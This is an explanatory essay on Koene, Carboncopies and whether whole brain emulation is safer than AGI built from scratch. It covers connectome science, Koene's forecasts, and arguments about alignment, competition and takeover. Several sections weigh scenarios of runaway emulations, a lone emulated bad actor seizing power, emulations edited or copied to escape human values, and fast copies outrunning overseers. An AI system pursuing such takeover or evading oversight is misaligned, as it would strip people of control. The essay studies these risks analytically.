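# Randal Koene and Carboncopies on Whole Brain Emulation as a Safer Path Than AGI Built from Scratch

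## Who is Randal Koene, and what is whole brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means measuring a particular brain and running a model that reproduces its functions on other hardware. The mind that would result is called an emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the best attempts so far, on worms and flies, reproduce only a handful of behaviours. Randal Koene, a Dutch-born computational neuroscientist, has pursued the goal since the 1990s and co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation to advance it. Supporters hope WBE will have medical uses and offer a way past the limits of the biological brain. Some also propose it as a safer path than building artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch. AGI means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

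### Koene and Carboncopies

According to Carboncopies' published history, Koene was studying in Delft in 1994 when he found Joe Strout's Mind Uploading Home Page, an early website about moving a mind into a machine, and joined its discussion group. He earned a master's degree in electrical engineering at Delft and a doctorate in computational neuroscience at McGill University, and later became a research professor at Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain. He led the creation of NETMORPH, software that simulates how networks of neurons grow, with VU University Amsterdam. From 2008 to 2010 he directed the neuroengineering department at Tecnalia, a large private research organisation in Spain, and then spent two years at Halcyon Molecular, a nanotechnology company in Silicon Valley.

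The foundation credits him with proposing the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. In 2007 he took part in a workshop on the subject at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the institute, published the outcome in 2008 as *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They divided the problem into three parts, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises as scanning the brain in enough detail, translating the scans into working models, and having computers that can run them.

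Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in May 2010 and held its first online workshop that June. On its early website, Carboncopies described its aim as substrate-independent minds (SIM), Koene's term for minds whose functions can run on more than one kind of hardware, as portable software can. The founders said they would not advocate any one method. The current mission statement is more specific: "To identify, facilitate, and conduct the research which will deliver whole brain emulation."

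Carboncopies is a small, volunteer-supported non-profit. Much of its work is bringing specialists together and teaching, through public workshops, talks, a mini-course, and a series that began in 2019 and 2020 to update the 2008 roadmap with some of the roadmap's original participants. It also does its own research where it sees gaps left by others. It wants emulation soon, arguing that people alive today would then be more likely to benefit, but adds that access must be universal and fair.

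### What each approach copies from a human

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field. It uses Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the target's internal causal processes at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

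Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write very much like the diarist, but if a user asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to specify the diarist's brain.

Substrate-independent minds, neuromorphic AI and de novo AGI differ in how much they copy from human minds and brains. A substrate-independent mind in Koene's sense copies the most, because the working functions of one person's mind, including memories, carry over to new hardware. WBE is the technical process for getting there. Neuromorphic AI borrows general principles from brains, such as neurons that communicate in brief pulses, without copying any particular person's brain. De novo AGI, which people design or train from scratch,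 need not follow how brains work at all. Today's language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, but that writing is something minds produce, like the diary. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

A system's hardware does not determine which of these it is. Carboncopies notes that an emulation might run on chips that look a lot like neuromorphic ones.

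### The two routes

Carboncopies says any emulation needs three kinds of data. The first is the connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The second is the local response functions, which describe how each part of the circuit reacts to its inputs. The third is the rules by which connections and responses change with experience, without which the emulation could not form memories. The foundation describes two ways to collect this data and build an emulation from it.

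Gradual replacement uses neural prostheses, devices that take over the job of a piece of brain tissue. Researchers record the signals that enter and leave a small region of a living brain, fit a model to them, and replace the region with an implant that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. They repeat this region by region until no biological part of the brain remains, at which point the artificial brain might still sit inside the patient's skull. The nearest precedent is the prosthesis that Ted Berger's group at the University of Southern California has been developing for the hippocampus, a region that memory depends on. Carboncopies would call an accurate, patient-specific device of this kind a partial brain emulation. Part of the appeal is that each device could help patients even if nobody ever replaced a whole brain.

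The alternative starts from a preserved brain:

1. Fix the brain chemically after death, so that its fine structure stays in place.
2. Cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick.
3. Image every section, usually with an electron microscope, at a resolution that shows individual synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals).
4. Align the images by computer and trace each neuron through the stack. People then proofread the result, looking for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two.
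5. Give every neuron and synapse in the map its parameters, and run the whole as a model with a real or simulated body.

The last step is the difficult one. Dead tissue shows where the connections are but is no longer active, so the modeller has to infer how each part behaved from its structure or from recordings made while the brain was alive.

### System identification, and why Koene wanted a different roadmap

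Koene made this complaint about the 2008 report in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI safety. He said those involved pretty much agreed that the report was not a roadmap, since it laid out no concrete plan by which emulation would be feasible. He said it concentrated almost entirely on acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what a component does from its inputs and outputs, well enough to build a model that does the same.

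Koene used the example of an unknown electronic component, a black box. An engineer studying it would first decide which signals matter. Here they are ones and zeros, represented by voltages above and below some threshold, and the engineer can ignore others, such as the heat the component gives off. The engineer would then find the function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Koene argued that researchers could do the same with brain tissue by drawing a box around some part of the brain, choosing the signals of interest going in and out, and modeling the transformation between them.

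Koene's working example was Berger's prosthesis, which relies on a mathematical tool called a Volterra expansion. For a single input x and output y, it has the general form

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a)·x(t−a) + ΣΣ k₂(a,b)·x(t−a)·x(t−b) + …

The k₁ term gives the effect of a single earlier input, which depends on how long ago it arrived. The k₂ term adds the extra effect of two inputs in combination, and later terms do the same for larger groups. Experimenters estimate the k's from recordings. The formula doesn't include ion channels or proteins, so the method can work on tissue that nobody fully understands.

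The size of the box matters. A single box around the whole brain, fitted to behaviour, would yield only what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, because its inner workings need not resemble the brain's. Koene proposed breaking tissue into many small subsystems, identifying each, and combining them using a map of their connections. He had a hunch, which he stressed was only a hunch, that the timing of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire, would often be enough detail, with deeper measurement needed in some places. He thought mapping every protein in a brain was less likely to be necessary.

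Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that passive recordings often do not determine a model's parameters uniquely, so quite different models can fit the same data. Experimenters have to intervene as well, by switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring what follows.

Researchers must then check the reconstruction, but nobody knows the correct answer for a real brain. The Brain Emulation Challenge, which took shape in 2024, is the foundation's attempt to get around this problem by using computer-generated synthetic brains whose ground truth is known in advance. Anyone who reconstructs a working model from the data of such a brain can compare it with the original. Carboncopies regards translating brain data into verifiably correct working systems as the main hurdle to a complete example of emulation. The Challenge tests methods of reconstruction, but only biological data can show whether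 the synthetic tissue resembles real tissue closely enough for a good result to carry over.

### How far the science has got

Wiring maps have advanced furthest. The first, published in 1986, covered the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and combined data from several animals. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. In September 2026, the journal *Cell* published the complete wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI, a British public funder that helped pay for the work, reports 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and imaged each one by repeatedly scanning its surface and shaving off an extremely thin layer. The imaging took seven electron microscopes a year.

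In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report that a complete map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord is now available too. They also describe a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from a single larval zebrafish, the kind of data that system identification requires. The fully proofread zebrafish map was not yet available.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest in a human is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, but a human brain has some 86 billion neurons.

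The best-known use of a finished map is a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The model includes little besides the wiring, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge and fires on reaching a threshold, and all the neurons have the same settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, multiplied by a single constant that the researchers tuned by trial and error for the whole brain. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the feeding circuits in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is a striking result for such a crude model, and good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function, at least in flies. But as Schons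 points out, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not learn, fly or court a mate.

In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, attached a version of this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's main claim, but Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. The model steers it through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly the neurons act on the body. Vision barely influences behaviour, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The company says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough.

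After the September release, hobbyists used the male fly's connectome to play video games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies".

This is because, as he points out, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. Electron microscopy also reveals little about which receptors and signalling molecules are present. These gaps can matter even in the worm, which has the most thoroughly mapped nervous system of any animal. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light, imaged the response across the head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons.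 The signal flow often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also signal chemically outside their synapses.

Simulating more neurons does not make up for missing data either. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan that was about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

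### Koene's forecast

In the 2014 interview, Koene said the fruit fly was a better test than the worm, whose few neurons are so specialised that each is more like a whole region of a human brain. Muehlhauser asked when scientists would emulate a fruit fly. Koene said that if the mapping of brain activity developed over the next five years as connectomics had over the previous five, a project to map and emulate the fly might be worth proposing in five to seven years, and would take another eight to ten. He estimated that a first draft emulation was about 15 to 17 years away at the earliest, which means 2029 to 2031.

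The condition has only partly held. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recording has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm, mostly at speeds too slow to catch individual spikes. Researchers have made more progress in mapping the brain's structure than in recording its function, which Koene thought the 2008 report had neglected.

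His date still looks reasonable. Schons, writing in 2026, expects that a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as the fly, could arrive between 2029 and 2034. That overlaps with Koene's range, but he was guessing at the earliest possible date, so only an earlier success could have proved him wrong.

Estimates for humans are much less precise. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades off. Schons's optimistic estimate is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will bring the date much closer, because the slow steps involve handling physical tissue. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. A generic human emulation would have a human brain's architecture but wouldn't be a copy of any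 particular person, so it would fall short of Koene's original goal.

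## Why might emulated humans be safer than AGI built from scratch?

The safety case for emulation consists of three arguments. An emulation would be a familiar kind of mind, whereas AGI built from scratch might have any goal. Emulation would also let humans keep pace with machine intelligence. Koene has also argued on evolutionary grounds that minds confined to one biological niche will eventually lose out to minds that can adapt. He made some version of all three arguments in a chapter for the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, but by 2019 he was treating the comparison with AGI as an open question.

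### A known kind of mind

People have a lot of practice judging other people. They can look at someone's record, talk to those who know them, and form a reasonable idea of what that person wants and how far to trust them. An accurate emulation would begin with one person's memories and motives, so the same evidence would apply to it. AGI built from scratch has no such record, and its goals could be whatever its design or training happened to produce.

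Koene made a fairly modest version of this argument in 2012. He expected the first substrate-independent minds to be essentially human, and therefore comprehensible and in some ways predictable. He wrote that nobody could tell whether a superior AI would share the human interest in creative complexity or prefer monotonous regularity. He also thought emulation was less likely to lead to a sudden takeoff, in which a system rapidly becomes more capable by improving itself, because nobody designed the human brain to improve itself by building its own successors.

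The boldest statement comes from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies. In May 2023 it held a two-day workshop in Oxfordshire for about thirty researchers, including Koene. The resulting report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". A system is aligned if its goals fit human interests. Foresight suggests that such minds might lessen the risk from unaligned AGI if AGI does not arrive too soon, a concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly, and the hurry does not create other risks or ethical problems.

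The word "simply" is too strong, because people sometimes do terrible things, and an accurate copy of a ruthless person would be ruthless. A human origin does narrow the range of likely goals, which helps when the alternative is a mind whose goals nobody can read. But much of the benefit comes from choosing whom to emulate, and that requires copying a particular person. If the first human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, there will be no record of past conduct to check. Koene's claim also covers only early emulations, before anyone has altered them.

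### Koene's argument from competition

Koene's main argument in 2011 had little to do with AI. He set it out in an essay, *Pattern Survival versus Gene Survival*, which Carboncopies recommended on its early website as a full-length rationale for its work. The same year Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, the abstract for what became the 2012 chapter, condensed it to a page. The full version runs like this:

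1. Selection happens wherever some things last and others do not. When a dense asteroid hits a porous one, one of them is likelier to come out intact.
2. Evolution fitted human bodies and drives to one niche, the Earth's biosphere of the last few million years. A mind that does well there need not do well anywhere else.
3. Environments change. If many kinds of intelligence face a long series of new environments, most will sooner or later meet one that defeats them. Those that can redesign themselves on purpose should cope much sooner than those that have to wait for lucky mutations.
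4. Over long enough stretches, most of the space and time that intelligence influences will therefore belong to minds that can adapt themselves in pursuit of goals. Koene called this the Cosmic Dominance Theorem, though it is an informal argument and he gave no proof.
5. What people value in themselves is mostly the pattern of their mental life, the characteristic way each of them takes in, represents and uses experience. They care less about whether a particular sequence of DNA survives.
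6. So they should try to secure the survival of those patterns, and for that their minds must be able to move to new hardware.

The claims about selection are plausible, but they don't favour emulation over AGI built from scratch. Software designed from scratch can already move between machines, and its designers can probably change it more easily than anyone could change a copied brain. If adaptability decides who dominates, AGI might well win. The argument gives people a reason to want human minds among the adaptable ones, but it doesn't show that a world with such minds would be safer.

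Koene acknowledged that the claim about what people value is a matter of preference. He held that there is no universal purpose and that goals come from evolved drives and acquired tastes. Someone who cares more about their grandchildren than about the survival of their own way of thinking would not be mistaken.

In the abstract, Koene calls WBE "the most conservative approach" to substrate-independent minds, out of six known technology paths. The claim is about engineering rather than safety. Ford (2012) asked him in *SIM, Emulation, Structure & Function* why he pursued a conservative approach, and Koene said there was no choice at the moment. Neuroscientists had spent a century on the lowest levels, such as the types of neuron and synapse and how to measure them, but knew too little about higher mental functions for anyone to build an optimised mind from the top down. Copying the mechanism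 in detail avoids that problem.

That has both benefits and drawbacks for safety. Koene told Ford that reconstructing a circuit is still a step short of understanding what it does. The operators of an emulation could have access to every operation in it without understanding what those operations do.

Philip Rubin, a cognitive scientist whose commentary follows Koene's chapter in the book, thought that reverse engineering a brain requires knowing something about what it is for. He asked how one would emulate a chair. A person sits on it, a mouse might shelter under it, and an elephant might crush it, so what a chair is depends partly on who is using it. Brains, he argued, also work in a context of bodies, surroundings and culture, and he was disappointed that so many forward-looking ideas about brains leave this out.

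Rubin did not discuss safety, but his criticism is relevant to it. If an emulation leaves out something important, it may not behave like the original person, and nobody can judge it by that person's record. On this kind of worry, Koene told Ford that if a model misses the interesting effects, researchers can include more of the signals or widen the boundary, perhaps to include the spinal cord and the nerves of the gut. In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, he accepted that an emulation might need at least the perception of arms, legs and sight, but he did not think this a fundamental problem. Rubin's point about culture is also weaker against copying an adult's brain, which has already absorbed its culture, than against building a brain from general principles.

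### Might superintelligent AI be impossible?

Koene wrote in the abstract that "truly general super-intelligent AI may be impossible to develop or evolve". If so, the worst danger that emulation might reduce will never exist, which would weaken any safety case for emulation.

The idea came from Gildert, his co-founder at Carboncopies. *The Darwin Escape*, a carboncopies.org post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, explains the worry behind it. Natural selection tuned human drives and rewards for survival, and every human goal traces back to them. Only a narrow range of behaviour, which Gildert called a catchment area, keeps an intelligent creature alive. A mind that realises its drives serve only survival, and that survival has no further purpose, might lose its reason to act. A superintelligent AI that could rewrite its own rewards would eventually reach this point. It might then do nothing,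 shut itself down, or lose out to competitors whose drives were intact.

This reasoning is weak. An agent can keep pursuing a goal without believing that it has an ultimate justification, as many people do. Koene himself held that reason is only a tool for reaching goals that come from elsewhere. If so, learning that a goal has no ultimate justification gives an agent no reason to drop it. An AI could also do a great deal of damage before it lost interest, or without ever being fully general.

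If the reasoning did hold, it would also be a problem for emulation. Koene also concluded from it that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most modifications could endanger its survival. Yet for him, much of the appeal of a substrate-independent mind is that people could modify it. He suggested that access to an emulation would let experimenters try small changes, test the results over short periods while keeping the original functions available, and undo whatever went wrong. This is sensible, but it would miss a change whose bad effects took years to appear.

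In the chapter, Koene distanced himself from the claim. He credited the idea to Gildert and left open whether the obstacle was real. He then treated superintelligent AI as a risk to human existence, an assumption the argument about keeping pace depends on.

### Keeping pace with machine intelligence

On its early website, Carboncopies said one reason for its work was "to keep up with the capabilities of machine intelligence". It also mentioned back-up copies of minds, and better survival odds for a species that can live in more kinds of environment. Both benefits would apply whether or not anyone built AGI.

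In his chapter, Koene explained why keeping up would matter for safety. He first rejected the obvious alternative, an AI guardian with permanently friendly goals, as a contradiction in terms. People build AI because it can learn, but he argued that a system that keeps changing cannot keep a fixed utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. Learning, or even a stray cosmic ray, could shift that function slightly, and a small shift can have a large effect over time, just as a nudge to a distant asteroid can make it miss the Earth. But an AI too constrained to change could not deal with new dangers.

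A system can revise its beliefs about the world without changing what it wants, so learning doesn't make goal drift inevitable. Koene made a stronger argument when he said that nobody had shown how to guarantee stable goals in a system that learns, or how to specify goals that people would be happy with. But human values also drift, so if drift rules out a trustworthy AI guardian, it rules out a trustworthy emulated one too.

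Koene's own solution relied on a balance among agents of similar intelligence, rather than on anyone being trustworthy. He argued that none of the seven billion people then alive could subjugate all the rest, because others of similar intelligence would quickly act against them. He generalised this into the Red Queen's Hypothesis, which holds that competition and collaboration keep the leaders in check where there are enough adaptable agents of similar intelligence. He named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Humans benefit from such a balance only if they are among those agents. Expecting to control a more advanced intelligence, he wrote, would be like laboratory mice regarding the experimenter as a tool for their own purposes. He thought the best way for humans to remain among those agents was to merge with their own tools.

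Koene's argument could work even if emulations were rather selfish, provided there were many of them and none got far ahead, whereas Foresight's works only if they have good values. Koene conceded that he did not know whether a fast takeoff could break the balance before the takeoff ran into resource limits.

The balance also disadvantages people outside it. Koene wrote that people who do not become substrate-independent are in effect choosing to be less competitive, and that the consequences follow. Carboncopies wants everyone to have access to emulation, but some people would refuse it. For them, a world run by emulations might be better than one run by AGI, but only if the emulations treated them well, so their safety would still depend on the emulations' values.

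### The 2019 workshop

On 16 March 2019 Carboncopies held a workshop on emulation and AI safety, which it streamed live for more than five hours. Koene spoke first. The programme then featured his interviews with three guests: Sandberg, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study threats to humanity. Panels that included members of the foundation's board discussed the talks, and viewers could type in questions or call. Carboncopies (2019) set four main questions, each with a label:

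- **BCI** (brain–computer interface): How would a high-bandwidth connection between a living human brain and an advanced AI affect safety? The organisers also asked what would count as high bandwidth, given that neurons typically fire at most about 100 times a second.
- **WBETAKEOFF**: Could an emulation on suitable hardware rapidly improve itself, as some people expect AI to do?
- **AIACCEL**: Which activities or insights in emulation research might speed up the arrival of runaway AI, and how do they differ from those of ordinary neuroscience?
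- **MERGE**: What would a merger of humans and machines through emulation look like, and could it make AI safer?

The organisers, Carboncopies, complained that people who warn of a runaway emulation do not explain how it would happen, but also said that the merger scenarios needed clarifying.

In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a write-up of the event, board member Keith Wiley (2019) reports that Koene asked in his opening remarks whether emulation would ease the problem, by letting humans keep pace with AI, or make it worse. Koene said it could make things worse if a lone bad actor became an emulation and gained godlike power over everyone else, or if the research revealed the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. He and Sandberg later concluded that the research would not necessarily reveal that insight. Koene also wondered whether anyone could predict what a brain–computer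 interface would do to the brain or the computer.

A lone bad actor is a serious problem for Koene's earlier argument, which depends on a balance among many agents of similar ability. Somebody has to be emulated first. If that person could copy themselves and run the copies faster than any biological brain, they might be too far ahead for anyone else to restrain.

Tallinn doubted that emulation was a practical way to keep up with AI. He said that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. The comparison is good because carmakers did not have to keep any part of the horse. AI designers can likewise use whatever works best, while an emulation has to keep the workings of a human brain, at least at first.

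Wiley records no reply from Koene, but Koene's 2012 chapter contains a partial reply. Faster processors, more memory and easy copying would help emulations as well as AI, whereas the horses in Tallinn's comparison had no such upgrades. But Koene admitted that he could not tell whether emulations and AI would benefit equally from better ideas about how to think. Tallinn's comparison is strongest here, because an emulation could adopt a better design only by giving up some of its human one. Tallinn raised the possibility of highly capable emulations that are no longer quite human.

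Goertzel objected more bluntly that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI, and he expected engineered AI to do better. One likely reason is that engineers can design software to be easy to change, while the brain's circuits did not evolve to be edited. Koene's recorded response was to ask what people should do to make a good outcome more likely. Wiley reports that Goertzel wanted AI research money to move from marketing and weapons to fields such as medicine and education.

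If Goertzel is right, a runaway emulation is less likely, which supports what Koene wrote in 2012. But an emulation that improves slowly will not keep pace with an AI that improves quickly. The argument from familiarity therefore conflicts with the argument about keeping pace. The more an emulation stays like the person it came from, the more likely AI is to outpace it, unless progress in AI is slow or emulations have a long head start.

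### How firmly does Koene hold the view?

Koene was most definite in the 2012 chapter, where he saw a strong case for achieving some form of substrate-independent mind before superhuman AI arrived. He thought there might be little to lose by deliberately speeding up emulation instead of AI. He also believed taking part in the change would itself reduce the risk.

He already saw dangers in December 2011, when he said in a podcast interview that somebody might misuse insights from the work. He also worried about an arms race and about who would control the information that makes up a person's mind. He answered that the status quo is not safe either, and that people who take the problems seriously should be the ones developing the technology.

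Koene has been more guarded since then. In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser for MIRI, an AI safety group, neither man asked whether emulation would be safer than AGI. In 2019 Koene presented both possibilities. His talk at the 2023 meeting, where the organisers made the strong claim about alignment, was technical. Foresight Institute summarises the talk as advice on reaching emulation sooner through system identification, better validation and limits on cumulative error. An undated list of takeaways from another Foresight Institute session, *Neurotech BCI WBE Q&A with Randal Koene, Carbon Copies*, includes the view that people tend to overhype the extremes of technology, "either destruction or salvation", and that something in between is more likely.

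Koene has therefore argued that emulation would be a safer route, but it is Foresight that claims emulations would be aligned simply because they come from human brains.

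## Would an emulated human stay trustworthy?

The argument that an emulation would be a known kind of mind relies on the original person's record. That record is good evidence only if the copy is accurate, stays like the original, and lives in circumstances where past behaviour is still a guide. Any of these conditions could fail by accident, and people might break some of them on purpose because a changed emulation could be more useful to them.

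### Errors in the copy and an unfamiliar life

An emulation could pass its first tests and still become a different person. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, the main uncertainty is in the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. The faster rules for how neurons respond to their inputs seem to tolerate errors, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. The slow rules seem more sensitive. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, some sedatives impair the formation of memories, and a tiny inherited difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong slow rules would probably still be recognisable, but its learning, emotions and personality might shift as they do in someone who takes a drug for years.

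Testers would struggle to catch this damage, because it would build up over days or weeks and wouldn't show in a few minutes of normal conversation. They could run the emulation for longer, but they would have little to compare it with. The slice-and-image method destroys the brain, and even a living original would have had different experiences since the scan. If the emulation became colder or more suspicious, the cause might be a faulty model or the shock of its situation.

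An emulated human would be in a very strange situation. Carboncopies' *Your Questions are Welcome!* compares adjusting to a new body with adjusting to a prosthetic leg, and points out that experienced drivers and kayakers come to feel their vehicles as extensions of themselves. The comparison is reasonable for bodies, but an emulation would also have to get used to the death of its original and to other people owning its hardware and being able to pause or copy it. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest post about Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, adds that different mental hardware might produce different emotions, with no guarantee that they would be as positive as ours.

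The memo questions whether even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. The doubt is fair, because a person's record shows how they behaved among equals who could argue with them, sack them or call the police. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do with powers no human has ever had.

### Changing an emulation's motives

Some supporters of emulation also want to change the minds it produces. In his 2011 abstract, Koene hoped that access to an emulation would allow changes to "even the reward functions of our minds", meaning whatever makes some outcomes feel worth pursuing. Carboncopies likewise lists easier modification of any mental function as an advantage of new hardware.

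The safety case rests on human motives, and a change to the reward functions could remove them. Koene set the condition that modified minds should keep their survival-oriented behaviour, but this protects the emulation rather than the people around it. An emulation that had lost its sympathy for others, or its guilt about hurting them, might still look after itself well. To keep the benefit of a human origin, experimenters would have to check that concern for others had survived, which is much harder to measure than survival-oriented behaviour.

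In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for MIRI on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulations more of a known quantity than AI. She thought they would probably improve humanity's chances. But she warned that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

At the 2019 workshop, Tallinn made a similar point about capable emulations that aren't quite human. According to Wiley, he spoke of an "uncanny valley", a phrase used for robots that unsettle people by looking almost human, and asked what would happen if sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity gave it some other advantage. In that case, emulation could trigger a takeoff in ways that AGI would not.

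Emulations could become less human without anyone intending it. An employer might find that an emulation edited to need less company, or to have fewer scruples, got more work done. Each edit might look minor, and competitors would be under pressure to match it. After enough edits, the original person's record would be very weak evidence of how the emulation would behave.

### Copying and selection

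Copying could have a similar effect even without any editing, because some people's copies would multiply faster than others'. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what would happen if copies were easy to make and some of them did not mind being deleted. An operator could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best performer as a template for the next round, and delete the rest.

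Most people would try to escape such an arrangement. Some might accept it out of devotion to a cause or because they regarded a near-identical copy as a form of survival. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

He expected competition to favour these groups. Employers would add copies until an emulation's wage only just paid for its hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for computers, and emulations that cared about their own survival would lose out. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed them could soon overpower one that did not. Superorganisms might also be readier to fight. Ordinary people would see a first strike as a catastrophe if it destroyed the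 enemy but retaliation killed 90% of their own side, while a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had new hardware.

This argument doesn't assume that anyone emulated is malicious. Willingness to die for a cause can look admirable in someone's record, and the danger depends on the cause. Carefully vetting individuals would therefore not be enough, because competition would determine which of them were copied most.

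Shulman also saw a use for superorganisms. An operator could test a saved state exhaustively and replace every copy before its values drifted, which would produce officials who stayed loyal to whatever they had set out to defend, whether a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival countries could form joint inspection teams from their own copies, and regularly return them to earlier saved states so that they could not pass on what they had seen. This could let countries enforce treaties that would otherwise collapse. He advised steering the first emulations in a benevolent direction through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

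### How much would speed matter?

Speed would make any of these failures harder to contain. If an emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed and its overseers take one day to notice a problem and act, the emulation will have had 1,000 days of its own time, or about 2.7 years. A thousand such copies would have had about 2,700 person-years between them. The speed and the number of copies are assumptions, not forecasts, and the total changes in proportion to either.

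Early emulations would probably fall far short of these figures. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Because the chips would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, current connections between them would limit an emulation to about five times human speed. At that speed, a one-day delay would give one emulation five days, and 1,000 copies about 14 person-years in total. At the memo's central estimate, those copies would need 20 million chips, half the world stock it projects for the end of 2026.

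Salamon used the same kind of arithmetic to argue for emulation. She reasoned that if the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, it would have 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures. Her argument works only if the emulations are trustworthy, because running faster lets them do more of whatever they choose.

Eckersley and Sandberg also focused on hardware in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), and concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, since more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger first group would give the lone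 bad actor Koene worried about in 2019 less chance of getting far ahead of everyone else.

The benefit of arriving sooner shrinks whenever computers improve faster than neuroscience. If human emulation comes in the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic estimate, plenty of fast hardware may already be available.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the danger depends on computer security. They judged emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. Open methods and code should make emulation safer if the computers that run it are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are not. They tentatively favoured open research and free software.

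### The 2024 Carboncopies post

Carboncopies has published a far more confident view. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) wrote that "with almost a 100% certainty" an emulation would not take over or destroy the world. The post presents this as the foundation's position and gives three main replies to worries about a malicious emulation.

The first argument is that an emulation would have human limits. A digitised person would need as long as anyone else to carry out a bad plan, which would give a justice system time to step in, and would probably lose interest along the way. Wong finds it hard to imagine someone staying angry enough to spend centuries plotting against humanity. This is a fair point about an accurate, unmodified emulation that runs at human speed, but it is much weaker if an operator can restart the emulation from the moment when its resolve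 was strongest, because then it never has time to get bored. An emulation could also try to seize power out of ambition or a sincere belief in a cause, without centuries of anger.

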